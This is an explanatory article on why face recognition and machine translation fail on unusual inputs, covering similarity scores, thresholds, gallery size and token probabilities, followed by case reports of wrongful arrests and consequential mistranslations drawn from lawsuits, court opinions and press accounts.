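# How face recognition and machine translation fail on unusual inputs

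## How the two systems work and what makes an input unusual

Face recognition automatically compares photographs of faces, either to check that a person is who they claim to be or to find out who they are. Machine translation automatically converts text from one language into another. Since the mid-2010s, both have run mainly on neural networks, which are large sets of adjustable numbers that developers tune on millions of examples until the output is right most of the time. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* estimates that 131 million Americans use face recognition every day, for instance to unlock a phone or a banking app. Yao (2026) writes in *Celebrating 20 years of Google Translate* that more than a billion people a month use Google to translate.

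Both systems do well on ordinary inputs. With a cooperative subject and good light, the best face recognition systems make a mistake about once in a thousand attempts, and the University of Edinburgh's *Future of AI* describes translations between English and Spanish as often flawless. Problems arise when the photograph or text is unusual. Police have arrested people because of wrong matches, and translation models sometimes hallucinate, producing fluent text with no basis in the original. The steps of the computation explain much of this behavior.

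### From a photograph to a similarity score

A face recognition system first has to find the face. A detector, usually a separate neural network, scans the image and returns a box around each region that resembles a face. Errors can begin at this step. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tested commercial algorithms on police mugshots and examined the few searches in which the best algorithms missed the right person. Its *Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2019) reports that some of those photographs contained a second face printed on a T-shirt, and some contained no face. The rules of the *Watchlist Challenge* (2024), a competition in finding and identifying faces, treat any false detection as an unknown person, because a system could otherwise identify a patch of wallpaper as a known person.

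Next, the software aligns the face by locating a few landmarks, such as the eyes and the corners of the mouth, then rotating and scaling the crop until they sit at standard positions. A head in profile hides half of the landmarks, and a hood or a bandage may hide more. The crop then comes out skewed, and the error carries into the later steps.

Another neural network turns the crop into an embedding, the list of numbers by which the system represents the face. In the simplest form of training, developers show the network two photographs. If both show one person, the training procedure shifts the network's parameters (tens of millions of numbers) so that the two embeddings move closer together; if they show two people, it shifts them so that the embeddings move apart. A well-known refinement works on three photographs at a time, as Kim, Jain and Liu (2025), in *50 Years of Automated Face Recognition*,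 explain: an anchor, a second photograph of the same person, and a photograph of someone else. Training then aims for

distance(anchor, same person) + margin < distance(anchor, someone else)

for as many triples as possible. Newer methods place all the embeddings on the surface of a sphere and work with the angles between them.

The network learns whatever features distinguish the people in its training photographs, under the conditions of those photographs. Developers don't specify what a nose is or which features stay the same as a person ages. MS-Celeb-1M, one of the training sets academic developers use, contains ten million pictures of about 100,000 public figures. The trained network also works on people outside the training set, as intended. But Kim and colleagues note that an embedding mixes all the visible cues, including scars, expression and age, and that it is hard to tell which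 of them contributed to a given match.

The system then compares the embedding of the probe image (the photograph of the unknown or claimed person) with the embedding of a stored photograph by computing a similarity score, often the cosine of the angle between the two. Scales vary by vendor, so a score is meaningful only within the system that produced it. In NIST's illustration of a search, for example, the top candidate scores 3.142 and the runner-up 2.998. A similarity score is not the probability that two photographs show the same person, and the Federation of American Scientists gives a similar warning about the confidence levels that some products display. A low score can come from two different faces or from a poor photograph of the same face.

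The last step is the threshold. If the score lies above it, the system reports a match.

### Verification, identification and the two error rates

In verification, the system makes a single comparison, such as between a traveller at the gate and the photograph in their passport. In identification, it compares the probe image with a gallery of stored photographs, which may hold a few hundred airline passengers or many millions of mugshots, and returns the people who score highest.

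An identification system can make different errors depending on whether the person is in the gallery. On a cruise ship, nearly everyone who walks up to the camera should be in it. At a casino with a watchlist of barred gamblers, almost nobody should be. When police search with a photograph from a crime scene, they don't know whether the person is in the gallery. The system therefore needs two error rates. The false positive identification rate is the share of searches for people who are *not* in the gallery that still return a match. The false negative identification rate is the share of searches for people who *are* in the gallery that fail to return them.

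A higher threshold brings fewer false positives but more misses. The algorithms that NIST tested in 2018 show how large this tradeoff can be. In a gallery of 12 million people, the best of them ranked the right person first in all but a few searches per thousand. When NIST set the threshold so that only one in 1,000 searches for absent people returned anybody, the most accurate algorithm in that comparison missed 7.9% of the people who were present. In many such misses, the right person can still rank first but with a score below the threshold. Algorithms have improved since then (NIST's *Face Technology Evaluations* now lists the test series as FRTE and FATE). Kim and colleagues cite a miss rate of 0.13% for visa photographs in a gallery of 12.4 million. The tradeoff remains as long as some strangers score higher than some bad photographs of the right person.

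### What a large gallery does to the odds

Suppose that a threshold lets through one false match per million comparisons. For verification that is very good. Now search a gallery of one million people for somebody who is not in it. Each comparison avoids a false match with probability 1 − 10⁻⁶. If the comparisons are independent, the chance of at least one false candidate is

1 − (1 − 10⁻⁶)^1,000,000 ≈ 0.63

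or about 63%. With a gallery of 100,000 it is just under 10%, and with ten million it is a near certainty. Nothing about the algorithm has changed between these cases.

NIST did the sum in the other direction. Its testers ran 331,254 searches for absent people against 26.1 million photographs, which makes about 8.6 trillion comparisons. To hold false positives to one search in 400, an algorithm could afford only about one false match per ten billion comparisons. (Strictly, this conversion makes sense only for algorithms that compare the probe image with every stored photograph in turn, and some take shortcuts.)

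Grother, Hom and colleagues (2021), in *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 7*, simulated airport boarding with a gallery of 420 passengers, at a threshold where one in 3,333 searches for people not on the flight returned a match. Dividing by 420 gives roughly one false match per 1.4 million comparisons. If an airport kept that threshold at a security checkpoint with 42,000 expected travellers, the same formula implies that about 3% of searches for people not in the gallery would return a match, a hundred times the original rate. Grother and colleagues also tested the larger gallery with the rate held at one in 3,333. The algorithm that did best on the small gallery, with one stored photograph per traveller, failed to match 0.13% of travellers there and 0.61% in the gallery of 42,000. *Rank-1 Identity Consensus Predicts Gallery Enrollment in 1:N Face Matching* (2026) calls a fixed threshold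 brittle because the best value also shifts with the algorithm, the operating conditions and the demographics of the people in front of the camera, so operators have to work it out again for each deployment.

The independence assumption may not hold, because all the comparisons in a search share one probe image, and a blurred or half-hidden face may resemble many strangers at once. In an extreme case, one probe image in a hundred produces all the false matches, at a rate of one per 10,000 comparisons. The average is still one per million, but in a gallery of a million, ninety-nine searches in a hundred return no false candidates and the other returns about 100. The share of searches with a false positive is then 1%, rather than the 63% expected under independence. Real systems presumably fall between these two cases, so an average error rate can be a poor guide to the risk of error on an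 unusual input.

Larger galleries also contain better lookalikes. *What Happens to Accuracy When Photo Lineups Contain Non-Mated Rank-One Images* (2026) summarises a study by Pangelinan and colleagues in which the scores of non-matching people rose as the gallery grew, while the scores of true matches barely changed. A wrong candidate from a huge gallery will therefore tend to resemble the person in the probe image more than one from a small gallery, which makes the error harder to spot by eye.

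Everything so far assumes a threshold, but in criminal investigations it is usually set to zero. The software returns a ranked list of fixed length, say the fifty highest scores, and a person reviews it. NIST puts the false positive identification rate of such searches at 100%, because a search for anyone who is not enrolled still returns candidates. The list looks the same whether or not the right person is in the gallery. Suppose that four in ten of the people whom investigators look for are in the gallery. Then at least six in ten of the top-ranked candidates are the wrong person, however good the algorithm is. *Are you In or Out (of gallery)?* (2025) reports that the top candidate is usually correct when the right person is in the gallery, and ties the false arrests to searches where that person is not.

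### From source text to translation

A neural translation model first splits the source text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In the classic design, an encoder turns each token into an embedding and adjusts it to fit the surrounding tokens, so "bank" beside "river" gets a different embedding from "bank" beside "loan". Transformers, the type of network that researchers developed for translation in 2017, are especially good at using context this way. A decoder then produces the translation one token at a time. At each step, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given the source text and the translation so far. Software picks a token, adds it to the translation, and repeats the step until it picks an end marker.

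Write x for the source text and y for the translation, with tokens y_1, y_2 and so on. The probability of the whole translation is the product of the steps:

p(y|x) = ∏ p(y_t | y_<t, x)

where y_<t means all the tokens before position t.

Without context, the English sentence "He found a bat in the attic" can be translated into German in two ways. The animal is *eine Fledermaus*, and the bat used to hit a ball is *einen Schläger*. Suppose the model gives the animal a probability of 70% and the other meaning 30% (the figures are invented). German articles carry gender, so the model chooses between the two meanings when it produces the article, giving *eine* a probability of 0.7 and *einen* 0.3. After *eine*, *Fledermaus* follows with a probability close to 1. The user reads "Er fand eine Fledermaus auf dem Dachboden", which is correct, fluent German. The model would have produced the same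 sentence if it had given the animal 99.9%, so the user can't tell from the text how uncertain the model was.

If the software always picks the most likely token, every user gets the translation that means the animal. Assuming that the 70–30 split matches what people mean when they write this sentence, three users in ten get a wrong translation without a warning. Some systems keep several partial translations and choose the one with the highest product of probabilities at the end, but the user still sees only one. The 0.7 reflects which words tended to follow which in the training texts, much as a similarity score reflects what separated the faces in the training photographs, so it is not the chance that this particular writer meant the animal.

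A face recognition system with a threshold can return an empty list. Ordinary translation services have no equivalent, and the University of Edinburgh article reports that users tend to trust a translation that is easy to understand even when it is misleading. Sheets (2026), in *Get more context and understand translations more deeply*, announced that Google's Translate app would offer alternative translations, with an "understand" button for an explanation and an "ask" button for further questions, at first in the United States and India. Slator's *Google Updates Translate with AI-Powered Context and Interactive Features* describes this as a step beyond single-output translation. That seems fair, although Google presents the alternatives as help with idiom and tone. A list of alternative phrasings doesn't tell users that the source text has two meanings, and someone who doesn't know that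 "bat" has two senses has little reason to ask for an explanation.

### From sentence models to large language models

Google Translate started in 2006 with statistics about how often words and short phrases occur, and switched to neural networks in 2016. For years, neural translation services mostly translated one sentence at a time, so x in the formula above was a single sentence, and the computation used no information from the previous one.

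A large language model is a neural network that developers train to predict text of all kinds, and translation is one of many things it can do. The service places an instruction and the source text in one long sequence, and the model continues it. The formula stays the same, but x can now hold a whole document, along with a note about who the readers are. (One side effect is that instructions hidden in the source text reach the model through the same channel as the service's own.)

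Google brought its Gemini models into Translate in December 2025, starting in the United States and India with translation between English and nearly 20 languages. *Bringing state-of-the-art Gemini translation capabilities to Google Translate* (Yao, 2025) gives as its main example the idiom "stole my thunder", which was translated into Spanish as "me robó todo el protagonismo", roughly "stole all the limelight from me", rather than word for word as a phrase about literal thunder. Google chose this one example itself, so it illustrates the aim but is little evidence of how often the model succeeds.

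The changeover has been gradual. Engadget's *Google Translate now offers Gemini-assisted translations* describes an early version in which some iPhone users could choose "Fast" or "Advanced", with "Advanced" available only between English and French or Spanish. *日本！Gemini統合「Google 翻訳」展開拡大【Android】* (石井, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the Gemini version was reaching the Android app in Japan, where users could still switch back to a "Classic" model, but had not yet appeared there on the web or on iPhones. Business customers have a similar choice between a standard neural translation model and a "Translation LLM", both listed in Google Cloud's *Google translation offerings*. "Google Translate" therefore currently refers to more than one system, and a test result for it means little without the date and the model, and sometimes the country and the device.

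More context helps a system translate an ambiguous word, but a lone sentence about a bat has no context to use. Training may also make translations read more smoothly. In January 2026 Google released TranslateGemma, a set of general language models adapted for translation in 55 languages. According to CIOL's *Google Unveils TranslateGemma*, developers first trained the models on human translations and synthetic ones from Gemini, then used automatic scoring models to make the output more accurate and natural. Natural output is desirable, but it makes a wrong guess hard to spot.

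### Three kinds of unusual input

An input can be unusual because it is ambiguous, lacks information needed for the right answer, or differs from most of the training data.

An ambiguous input fits more than one answer, even when the input itself is clear. In face recognition, one example is a sharp portrait of an identical twin. When NIST enrolled one twin and searched with a photograph of the other, the score often passed even strict thresholds. Twins and other multiples make up 3.3% of recent births in the United States. In translation, the sentence about the bat is an example.

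When context is missing, the information needed for a correct answer exists but does not reach the system. Police wrongly arrested Christopher Gatlin for an assault after a grainy photograph of a hooded, partly covered face led them to him. The photograph did not show enough of the man in it to distinguish him from other people. In translation, the missing context can be an earlier sentence. To translate "The vase fell. It broke." into German, a translator needs *sie* for "it" because *Vase* is feminine. A model that receives only the second sentence lacks this information and will probably write *es*.

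An atypical input contains everything a competent person would need to recognise or translate it, but the training data held few examples like it. One example is a bruised or bandaged face. Friends would still recognise it, but injured faces were among the few mugshots that the best algorithms failed on in NIST's test. A translation example is a sentence with the slang word "mogging", which Yao lists among the terms that people increasingly look up. A model whose training texts predate the word's spread has seen almost no examples of it. Whole languages can also be atypical. Google Translate supports 249 of the world's roughly 7,000 languages, and training data is scarce for many of those 249.

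The distinction is useful because the remedies differ. More and better training data can make an atypical input ordinary. By 2018, a few algorithms could match side views to frontal photographs nearly as well as the best algorithms of about 2010 had matched frontal photographs to each other. But training cannot recover information missing from the input, such as a jawline covered by a hood. The remedy is then a better photograph or, in translation, the rest of the document. When a sentence is ambiguous, the remedy is to ask the writer what it means or to show two translations side by side.

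These categories overlap. If the next sentence says that the bat flew away, the earlier sentence was ambiguous only because context was missing. Twins are only partly ambiguous. In NIST's test, a twin's first photograph generally scored slightly higher against his own second photograph than against his brother's, so a finer embedding might separate some pairs. Gatlin's photograph probably fits two categories, because it lacked information and because a dim image of a man in a hood has little in common with the celebrity pictures on which developers train many of these networks.

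## Case reports: people misidentified by face recognition

Christopher Gatlin spent 17 months in jail after a face recognition search with a grainy photograph of a hooded man, and the Federation of American Scientists reports that clearing his name took two years. Cases like his show how a search result leads to an arrest, but most of the details come from lawsuits, so their reliability depends on the source. A complaint contains the plaintiff's allegations, and the phrase "upon information and belief" marks points that the plaintiff's lawyers believe but can't yet prove. The defendant's answer is no more neutral. Testimony under oath is stronger evidence, especially when a witness admits something against their own interest. Courts have established few of the facts in the cases below, because some ended in settlements and others are ongoing.

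### Two poor photographs

In January 2020, Detroit police handcuffed Robert Williams in front of his family and arrested him for theft. Face recognition software had matched a frame from a surveillance video to his old driver's licence photo. The Federation of American Scientists prints the two images side by side and comments that a person has a hard time telling whether they show the same man. After the match, police had put Williams's picture in a photo lineup, and a witness had chosen him. He spent about thirty hours in detention. In 2024 the city settled his lawsuit for $300,000.

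The case of Robert Dillon, a crab fisherman from Fort Myers, Florida, is documented in more detail, at least from his side. On November 2, 2023, a man at a McDonald's in Jacksonville Beach repeatedly asked a girl under twelve to leave with him. The next day, an officer watched the surveillance footage and took two pictures of the screen with his phone. According to *Dillon v City of Jacksonville Beach Complaint* (2026), those pictures became the probe images. The face in them was partly in shadow and turned away from the camera. Photographing a screen also adds glare and distorts the colors, which police could have avoided by exporting a frame from the original video.

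A sergeant at the Jacksonville Sheriff's Office ran the search. The investigating officer's notes record the result as "a 93% match on facial features" to Dillon. The 93% is a similarity score, not a probability, and it means little without the other candidates' scores. If the runner-up scored 92, the software barely distinguished between the two people. The complaint alleges that the sergeant did not pass on the number of candidates or their scores.

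It isn't certain which gallery he searched. The original complaint names FACES as the system used in Dillon's case. The Pinellas County sheriff runs this database for agencies across Florida, and it had more than 38.5 million images as of 2022. Dillon's lawyers filed a *First Amended Complaint* (2026) a month after the original. It drops the Pinellas sheriff as a defendant and says only that the Jacksonville office has access to FACES.

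Several facts suggested that Dillon was not the suspect. The restaurant's manager had described the suspect as a regular customer, and Dillon lives more than 300 miles away. On the phone, he told the investigator that he had a scar running from his hairline to his nose. Licence plate readers had not recorded either of his two vehicles in the county in the three days around the incident. The complaint says that the investigator left all of this out of his application for an arrest warrant. It also says that police never asked for the restaurant's mobile ordering records or older footage. The suspect had apparently placed a mobile order, and older footage might have included a better picture of a regular customer. A judge signed the warrant in August 2024. Dillon spent a night in jail, and prosecutors later dropped the case.

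Biometric Update's *Florida man's facial recognition match not probable cause for wrongful arrest* (2025) reports that the police deny the search was the only reason for the arrest, saying that two witnesses had also picked Dillon's photograph. The complaint describes only one witness, the manager, who wrote that she was "100% percent sure" but had been busy that night and had not heard the whole conversation. Press reports are an unreliable way to settle such differences, since CBS News' *Florida man blames wrongful arrest on "error-prone" AI facial recognition* gives Dillon's first name as Richard and puts the arrest in 2023.

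### How much a photo lineup adds

Police defend themselves on the grounds that a witness provides independent evidence. According to the complaint, the witness mostly repeats the software's error. A lineup like the one in Dillon's case has one photograph of the suspect and five of people police know to be innocent. If the suspect is innocent too, and resembles the culprit no more than the others do, a witness who picks somebody will pick him about one time in six. But a face recognition search selects a suspect because he resembles the culprit, while police select the other five because they resemble the suspect, so an innocent suspect is likely to be the best match to the culprit in the lineup.

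Some invented figures show how much this matters. Suppose that a witness picks a guilty suspect 90% of the time, an ordinary innocent suspect one time in six, and an innocent lookalike 70% of the time. A pick multiplies the odds that the suspect is the culprit by

P(pick | culprit) / P(pick | innocent)

which is 0.9 / 0.167 ≈ 5.4 for the ordinary suspect and 0.9 / 0.7 ≈ 1.3 for one who came from a search. If the chance was 40% before the lineup, the pick raises it to about 78% in the first case and only 46% in the second.

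Yu and Wessler, of the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), count at least seven wrongful arrests that followed lineups of this kind. Under the Williams settlement, Detroit police can no longer request an arrest warrant based only on a search result and a lineup. Indiana state law has a similar rule.

### An alert in a casino

The Peppermill casino in Reno, Nevada, uses face recognition to compare visitors with photos of people it has barred. On September 17, 2023, the software flagged Jason Killinger, a truck driver on a break, as a man called M.E. in court papers, with a reported match score of 100 percent. The casino had barred M.E. months earlier for sleeping there, according to *Complaint*, written by Killinger's lawyer (Keyser-Cooper, 2026).

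Killinger was carrying several identity documents, including a driver's licence that met the federal Real ID standard, with his photograph and a name that was not M.E.'s. Biometric Update's *Civil liberties groups join lawsuit over Reno PD reliance* reports that the police officer, Richard Jager, rejected the licence because Killinger's height differed by a couple of inches from the height on it. Jager came to suspect that someone at the motor vehicle department had helped Killinger get false papers. Our Town Reno's *City of Reno Now Faces Possible Liability* quotes a body-camera recording in which he concludes that the pictures show one person with "two different IDs with two different names". Jager assumed the match was correct and looked for ways to explain everything that contradicted it. His supervisor told him by phone to arrest Killinger so that fingerprints could confirm his identity.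 Killinger was detained for about four hours.

Unusually, a Reno police detective confirmed the mistake. She watched body-camera footage of the man who had received the original trespass notice and saw that he and Killinger were different people. She also found no evidence of a conspiracy at the motor vehicle department. Biometric Update's *Reno PD liability in facial recognition arrest lawsuit comes down to training* cites court records showing that she was then ordered not to write a report on her conclusion that the arrest was wrongful. According to Killinger's amended complaint, Jager testified in January 2026 that the arrest should never have happened. The city's lawyers have argued that he followed protocol.

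The remaining dispute is mostly about liability. The judge gave Jager qualified immunity, which protects officials from paying damages personally, but allowed Killinger to sue the city as well. The casino has settled. Separately, This Is Reno (2026), a local news outlet, says that the city attorney's office filed false statements in court about a conspiracy between one of the outlet's journalists and Killinger's lawyer. The outlet is involved in that dispute, so its account needs some caution, but the dispute doesn't affect whether the software flagged the wrong man.

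Two witnesses disagree about how often the system was wrong. The casino's security director testified to a false positive rate of around 10%, while a former guard swore that up to half of the alerts during his shifts were false. These figures probably describe the share of alerts that were wrong, not the share of ordinary visitors who set one off (the false positive identification rate), because guards would have no time for anything else if one in ten ordinary visitors triggered an alert. The share of wrong alerts depends heavily on how many barred people turn up. Suppose 10,000 ordinary visitors pass the cameras in a day and one in 1,000 triggers a false alert, making ten false alerts. If ten barred people also come and the system recognises them all, half of the day's alerts are wrong. If ninety come and are all recognised, one in ten is wrong. Both witnesses could therefore be right about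 different periods, although that is only a guess.

The guard also swore that he received up to a dozen false alerts a day with scores of 100 percent, some for people who looked nothing like the barred person. If so, the staff could learn very little from even the highest possible score. By the director's lower figure, police who arrested everyone the system flagged would still arrest the wrong person one time in ten.

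### An old photograph and a clear one

In Britain, Thames Valley Police had a security camera still of a man wanted for a burglary in Milton Keynes. A face recognition search of the Police National Database returned a picture of Alvi Choudhury, who lived 100 miles away in Southampton and had no convictions. The picture was more than four years old and was in the database only because he had previously been wrongfully arrested. Hampshire Police arrested him at Thames Valley's request and held him for almost ten hours. The officers who came to interview him agreed immediately that he was not the man in the still.

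This account comes from *How My Client Alvi Choudhury Was Wrongfully Arrested* by Choudhury's solicitor, Gould, who is pursuing a claim against the police. Gould does not give a similarity score. He thinks the officers who first reviewed the match noticed that both men were Asian and looked no further. The software may also have contributed, since government tests of the database's search tool found more false matches for Asian men than for white men.

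Face recognition can misidentify people even when the picture quality is good. In August 2024, a man tried to cash a suspicious cheque at a bank in Florence, Kentucky, and the bank's cameras recorded his uncovered face. Diario Judicial's *Que el algoritmo no te mande en cana* describes what followed. A detective searched with a frame from the footage, and the software linked it to a police photograph of Alain Vizcay Osorio and to a Facebook profile under another name. The detective decided that the profile was Osorio's, for reasons the court record does not explain. The pictures in the court file show two Black men with facial hair but different head shapes, haircuts and complexions. Osorio spent 15 days in custody in January 2025. Prosecutors dropped the charges after he showed that he had been at work in Nebraska when the man presented the cheque.

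In November 2026 a federal judge refused to dismiss Osorio's suit. ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026) reports that he reasoned the Constitution forbids an arrest based only on an uncorroborated conclusion by AI. At this stage a judge has to take the plaintiff's version of the facts as true, so the ruling is about the law, and Osorio still has to prove what the detective did.

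The detective's sworn statement in Osorio's case said that he had found the police photograph with "investigative tools". It did not mention face recognition or warn that the search result was only a lead. Police also received incomplete information about the search that misidentified Kimberlee Williams, a grandmother. After a series of fraudulent withdrawals in Maryland, an investigator at the bank's headquarters emailed a picture of the suspect to a national list of police and private investigators. Somebody on the list ran a search and replied with Williams's name. The bank's investigator told police in one Maryland county that the name came from face recognition software, but not who had run it or how. Police in two other counties heard only that the suspect had been "recognized". Williams spent six months in jail for withdrawals made while she was at home in Oklahoma.

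### Right match, wrong inference

A correct match can also lead to a wrongful arrest. In Jacksonville, an undercover officer was posing as a 13-year-old girl on the dating app Skout when a man who wanted to meet her sent two photographs. The sheriff's office searched the Florida database, which by then held about 40 million pictures, and the software correctly identified the face as that of a supermarket assistant manager. Police arrested him, but the sender was a sex offender who had copied the pictures from the assistant manager's Facebook page. Biometric Update's *With wrongful arrests, Jacksonville police show how not to use facial recognition* reports that police relied on the match alone. After the assistant manager posted bail, a court ordered him to live apart from his children, one of them an infant.

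An arrest after a face recognition search depends on two claims, that the face in the probe image belongs to a certain person and that this person committed the crime. The second claim nearly follows from the first when the image comes from a camera that filmed the crime, but not when a stranger sent it over the internet. In Jacksonville, the missing context was who had sent the photographs, which could not be determined from the face. A more accurate search would not have helped, because it would only have been more likely to find the person whose pictures had been stolen.

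In a harmless case from November 2018, a traffic camera in the Chinese city of Ningbo photographed a passing bus with an advertisement showing Dong Mingzhu, the head of the appliance maker Gree. The system recognised her and put her on a public screen as a jaywalker. The traffic police later deleted the record. The match was again correct, but the system could not tell a person crossing the road from a picture of one.

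The case of Angela Lipps may belong here too, although most reports treat it as a false match. In North Dakota, a woman used a forged US Army identity card to withdraw tens of thousands of dollars from banks. Police in West Fargo ran the card's photograph through software from Clearview AI, which claims to have collected more than 70 billion face images from the internet. The search returned a picture that Lipps, a 50-year-old grandmother in Tennessee, had posted on social media. A detective in neighboring Fargo obtained a warrant.

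Origo, a Hungarian news site relaying ABC News, reports that Fargo's police chief later admitted a misunderstanding. His officers had believed that the software had also searched with the banks' security footage, when it had processed only the card. The chief added that the person pictured on a forged card is not necessarily the person who used it. If the forger had taken a picture of Lipps from the internet, the software's match was correct, and the error was the inference that Lipps had used the card. If the card showed somebody else, the match was wrong too. In the lawsuit, Lipps calls the result a false positive, but the listed differences in build, features and tattoos are between Lipps and the woman in the bank footage, so they don't settle whose face was on the card.

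US Marshals arrested Lipps at gunpoint in July 2025 while she was looking after a neighbor's children. The jail released her on December 24, only after bank records placed her about 1,200 miles from the thefts. By then she had lost her home and her car. The face recognition search may not account for all of her time in jail. According to SocialMag's *Une grand-mère détenue six mois suite à une erreur de reconnaissance faciale*, she spent the first 108 days in a Tennessee jail over alleged probation violations in old, unrelated cases.

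Lipps is asking for $10 million. Biometric Update's *Police deny legal wrongdoing in arrest prompted by false facial recognition match* summarises Fargo's answer. Fargo denies breaking the law and says that its investigators used other methods alongside the search, but admits that its police had no written policy on face recognition and no in-house training. The admission is more credible than the denials because it hurts Fargo's own case.

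### Faces that identity checks reject

All of these people got into trouble because a system returned a match, but systems can also fail to match people with facial differences, such as large birthmarks, burn scars or conditions that change the shape of the face. Autumn Gardiner, a woman in Connecticut, has Freeman-Sheldon syndrome, which affects the muscles of the face. In 2025 she told Wired that the software at a driver's licence office had rejected one photograph of her after another.

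Several steps can fail here. The detector may not find a face, or the landmarks may lie far from the reference positions used for alignment. Even if both steps succeed, the network has to compute an embedding for a kind of face that was rare in its training data. These faces are atypical inputs in the sense of the previous section, because a clerk could usually match the person to their old licence without difficulty. Lowering the threshold for everyone would let more impostors through and would not help when the detector misses a face. A more practical remedy is to let people prove their identity another way, for example to a member of staff. Such rejections rarely lead to a police file or a lawsuit, so they are harder to trace than wrongful arrests.

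### Counting the wrongful arrests

Published counts of wrongful arrests in the United States differ. The Federation of American Scientists gives at least nine as of March 2026. Yu and Wessler listed fourteen people by name that spring, and Dillon's complaint put the number at fifteen in June. The last two figures come from the ACLU, which backs Dillon's suit, and both cover publicly known cases in which US police relied on an incorrect search result. The fifteenth person is most likely Jalil Richardson of North Carolina, whose case became public that June. Jacksonville police had jailed him for nearly three months over a stolen car.

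The figure of nine is harder to explain. By the ACLU's criterion, the count in March should have been thirteen, everyone on the list except Kimberlee Williams. The complaint gives the dates when most of the cases became public. Eight were public by the end of 2025, and Dillon's own case, which was in the news that year, makes nine. So the federation may have used a somewhat older list that also left out Killinger, whose arrest began with a search by a casino rather than by police. The federation says police arrested Gatlin in 2020, but the ACLU says August 2021.

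The complaint's dates also show that cases are slow to become public. For the twelve people with dates for both arrest and publicity, the median gap is nine and a half months. The gap was more than three years for Gatlin and nearly five for Kimberlee Williams. Any count for the last year or two is therefore probably too low. Osorio is on neither ACLU list, although police arrested him more than a year before the first one.

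These numbers can't be used to calculate an error rate, because mistakes become known only under certain conditions. The New York police alone made 2,878 arrests with the help of face recognition in their first five years of using it, but comparing the fifteen known mistakes with a national total of such arrests would be of little use in estimating how often mistakes happen. The person first has to learn that police ran a search. In Reno, Jager has said that he made up to hundreds of arrests based on the casino's matches before he met Killinger, and Killinger is the only Reno case on the list. The person also needs a good alibi. Yu and Wessler name four people who were arrested for crimes far from where they lived, and these cases may be known partly because distance makes innocence easy to prove. Someone who lives near the crime scene and was at home alone has much less evidence to show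 a prosecutor.

Dillon's complaint says that all the known cases followed one pattern, in which police treated the search result as nearly certain, had somebody confirm it by eye, and made the arrest without independent evidence. That is strong evidence that this sequence can put innocent people in jail. But the same selection applies here. When police check an alibi and drop the lead, there is no wrongful arrest to report, so the cases can't be used to estimate how often officers skip such checks.

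Most of the people in the fifteen known cases are Black. This is consistent with tests that find higher false match rates for Black people, but it could also happen if police ran more searches for Black suspects. There are too few cases to separate these explanations.

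## Case reports: mistranslations that had consequences

A mistranslation can also lead to an arrest, or to a court throwing out evidence. Some cases are better documented than others. One has a full court opinion based on interpreters' testimony. In several others, the police or the company responsible admitted the error to journalists. The examples from asylum papers and professional translators are anecdotes, and many lack the original wording.

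### Dialect words and rare names

In October 2017, a Palestinian construction worker posted a photo on Facebook of himself next to a bulldozer at his workplace in Beitar Illit, an Israeli settlement in the West Bank. The caption was يصبحهم, a colloquial Arabic way of wishing people good morning. Facebook's software translated it as "attack them" in Hebrew and "hurt them" in English. Israeli police arrested him on suspicion of incitement, realised their mistake while questioning him, and let him go.

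*Israeli police arrest Palestinian for 'good morning' Facebook post* (Magid, 2017) reports that officers connected the caption with the bulldozer because attackers had used such vehicles before. A police spokeswoman confirmed the mistaken arrest to Magid. The newspaper Haaretz gave other details, and claimed that no Arabic-speaking officer read the post before the arrest. Police would neither confirm nor deny these details, according to the Israeli news site Ynet.

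The cause of the error is uncertain. Readers discussed it in the comments on Language Log's *"Good morning" considered dangerous* (2017). One wrote that the caption literally means "may He make them spend the morning" and is short for a longer blessing. If the software dropped one letter, it would have read يصبهم, which can mean "hurt them". If it swapped a letter, it would have read يذبحهم, "he will slaughter them", but then the English output should have been stronger than "hurt". The verb also has a rare dictionary sense, "to attack by morning", which fits the Hebrew output but would be an odd choice for a system that usually picks common meanings. The dropped letter seems the best explanation of the English output. Each explanation is more plausible if the training texts contained few examples of the word, as one would expect for a colloquial form. Google Translate gave another reader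 "Become them", which is also wrong.

Facebook's software also failed on a name when the Chinese president Xi Jinping visited Myanmar in January 2020. Its English translations of Burmese posts, including a statement on the official page of the country's leader, Aung San Suu Kyi, called him "Mr Shithole". Facebook told Reuters, as quoted in Language Log's *President Shithole*, that its Burmese database did not contain Xi's name and that the system had guessed. In Burmese, the name sounds roughly like "shi kyin phyin". A man who had examined the Burmese post told the New York Times that this resembles "chi kyin phyin", or "feces hole buttocks". Similar Burmese words beginning with "xi" or "shi" produced the same translation. Facebook apologised, and Global Voices' *Facebook apologizes for translating Chinese leader Xi Jinping's name as Mr Shithole* (2020) reports that the correction took more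 than 24 hours.

An earlier Burmese error was less embarrassing but probably more dangerous. In 2018 Reuters found a Facebook post that called for killing Muslims. Facebook had translated it as "I shouldn't have a rainbow in Myanmar". Hundreds of thousands of Rohingya Muslims had recently fled a military crackdown in Myanmar, and Facebook was struggling to control hateful posts about them. Anyone who read the English translation would have seen nonsense instead of a threat. Facebook temporarily removed its Burmese translation feature after the Reuters report.

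### Ambiguous words

On September 21, 2017, a Kansas state trooper stopped Omar Cruz-Zamora because his car's registration was suspended. Cruz-Zamora spoke very little English and the trooper spoke no Spanish, so the trooper typed questions into Google Translate on his laptop and Cruz-Zamora read the translations off the screen. The trooper asked whether he could search the car, understood the answer as a yes, and found about 14 pounds of methamphetamine and cocaine.

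Google Translate had apparently rendered "Can I search the car?" as "¿Puedo buscar el auto?" *Buscar* means to look for something, whereas a police search calls for a different verb, such as *registrar*. English uses "search" for both and marks the difference with a preposition, as in "search *for* the car". When someone put the Spanish sentence back into Google Translate, it returned "Can I find the car?" Two professional interpreters testified that the translation was literal, but that a Spanish speaker would not necessarily understand it as intended.

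In *United States of America v. Omar Cruz-Zamora* (2018), the US District Court for the District of Kansas excluded the drugs from evidence because the government had not proved that Cruz-Zamora gave clear and informed consent. The judge did not find that he had definitely misunderstood the question. The patrol car's camera recorded his answers, but nothing recorded what the trooper typed or what appeared on the screen. The trooper wasn't sure whether he had written "the car" or "your car", so the mistranslation in the court opinion is a reconstruction. There is stronger evidence that Cruz-Zamora was generally confused. By one interpreter's count, he said nine times during the stop that he did not understand, and shortly before his apparent yes he asked "¿Cómo?" One interpreter translated this as "How?", and the other pointed out that it can also mean "What do you mean?"

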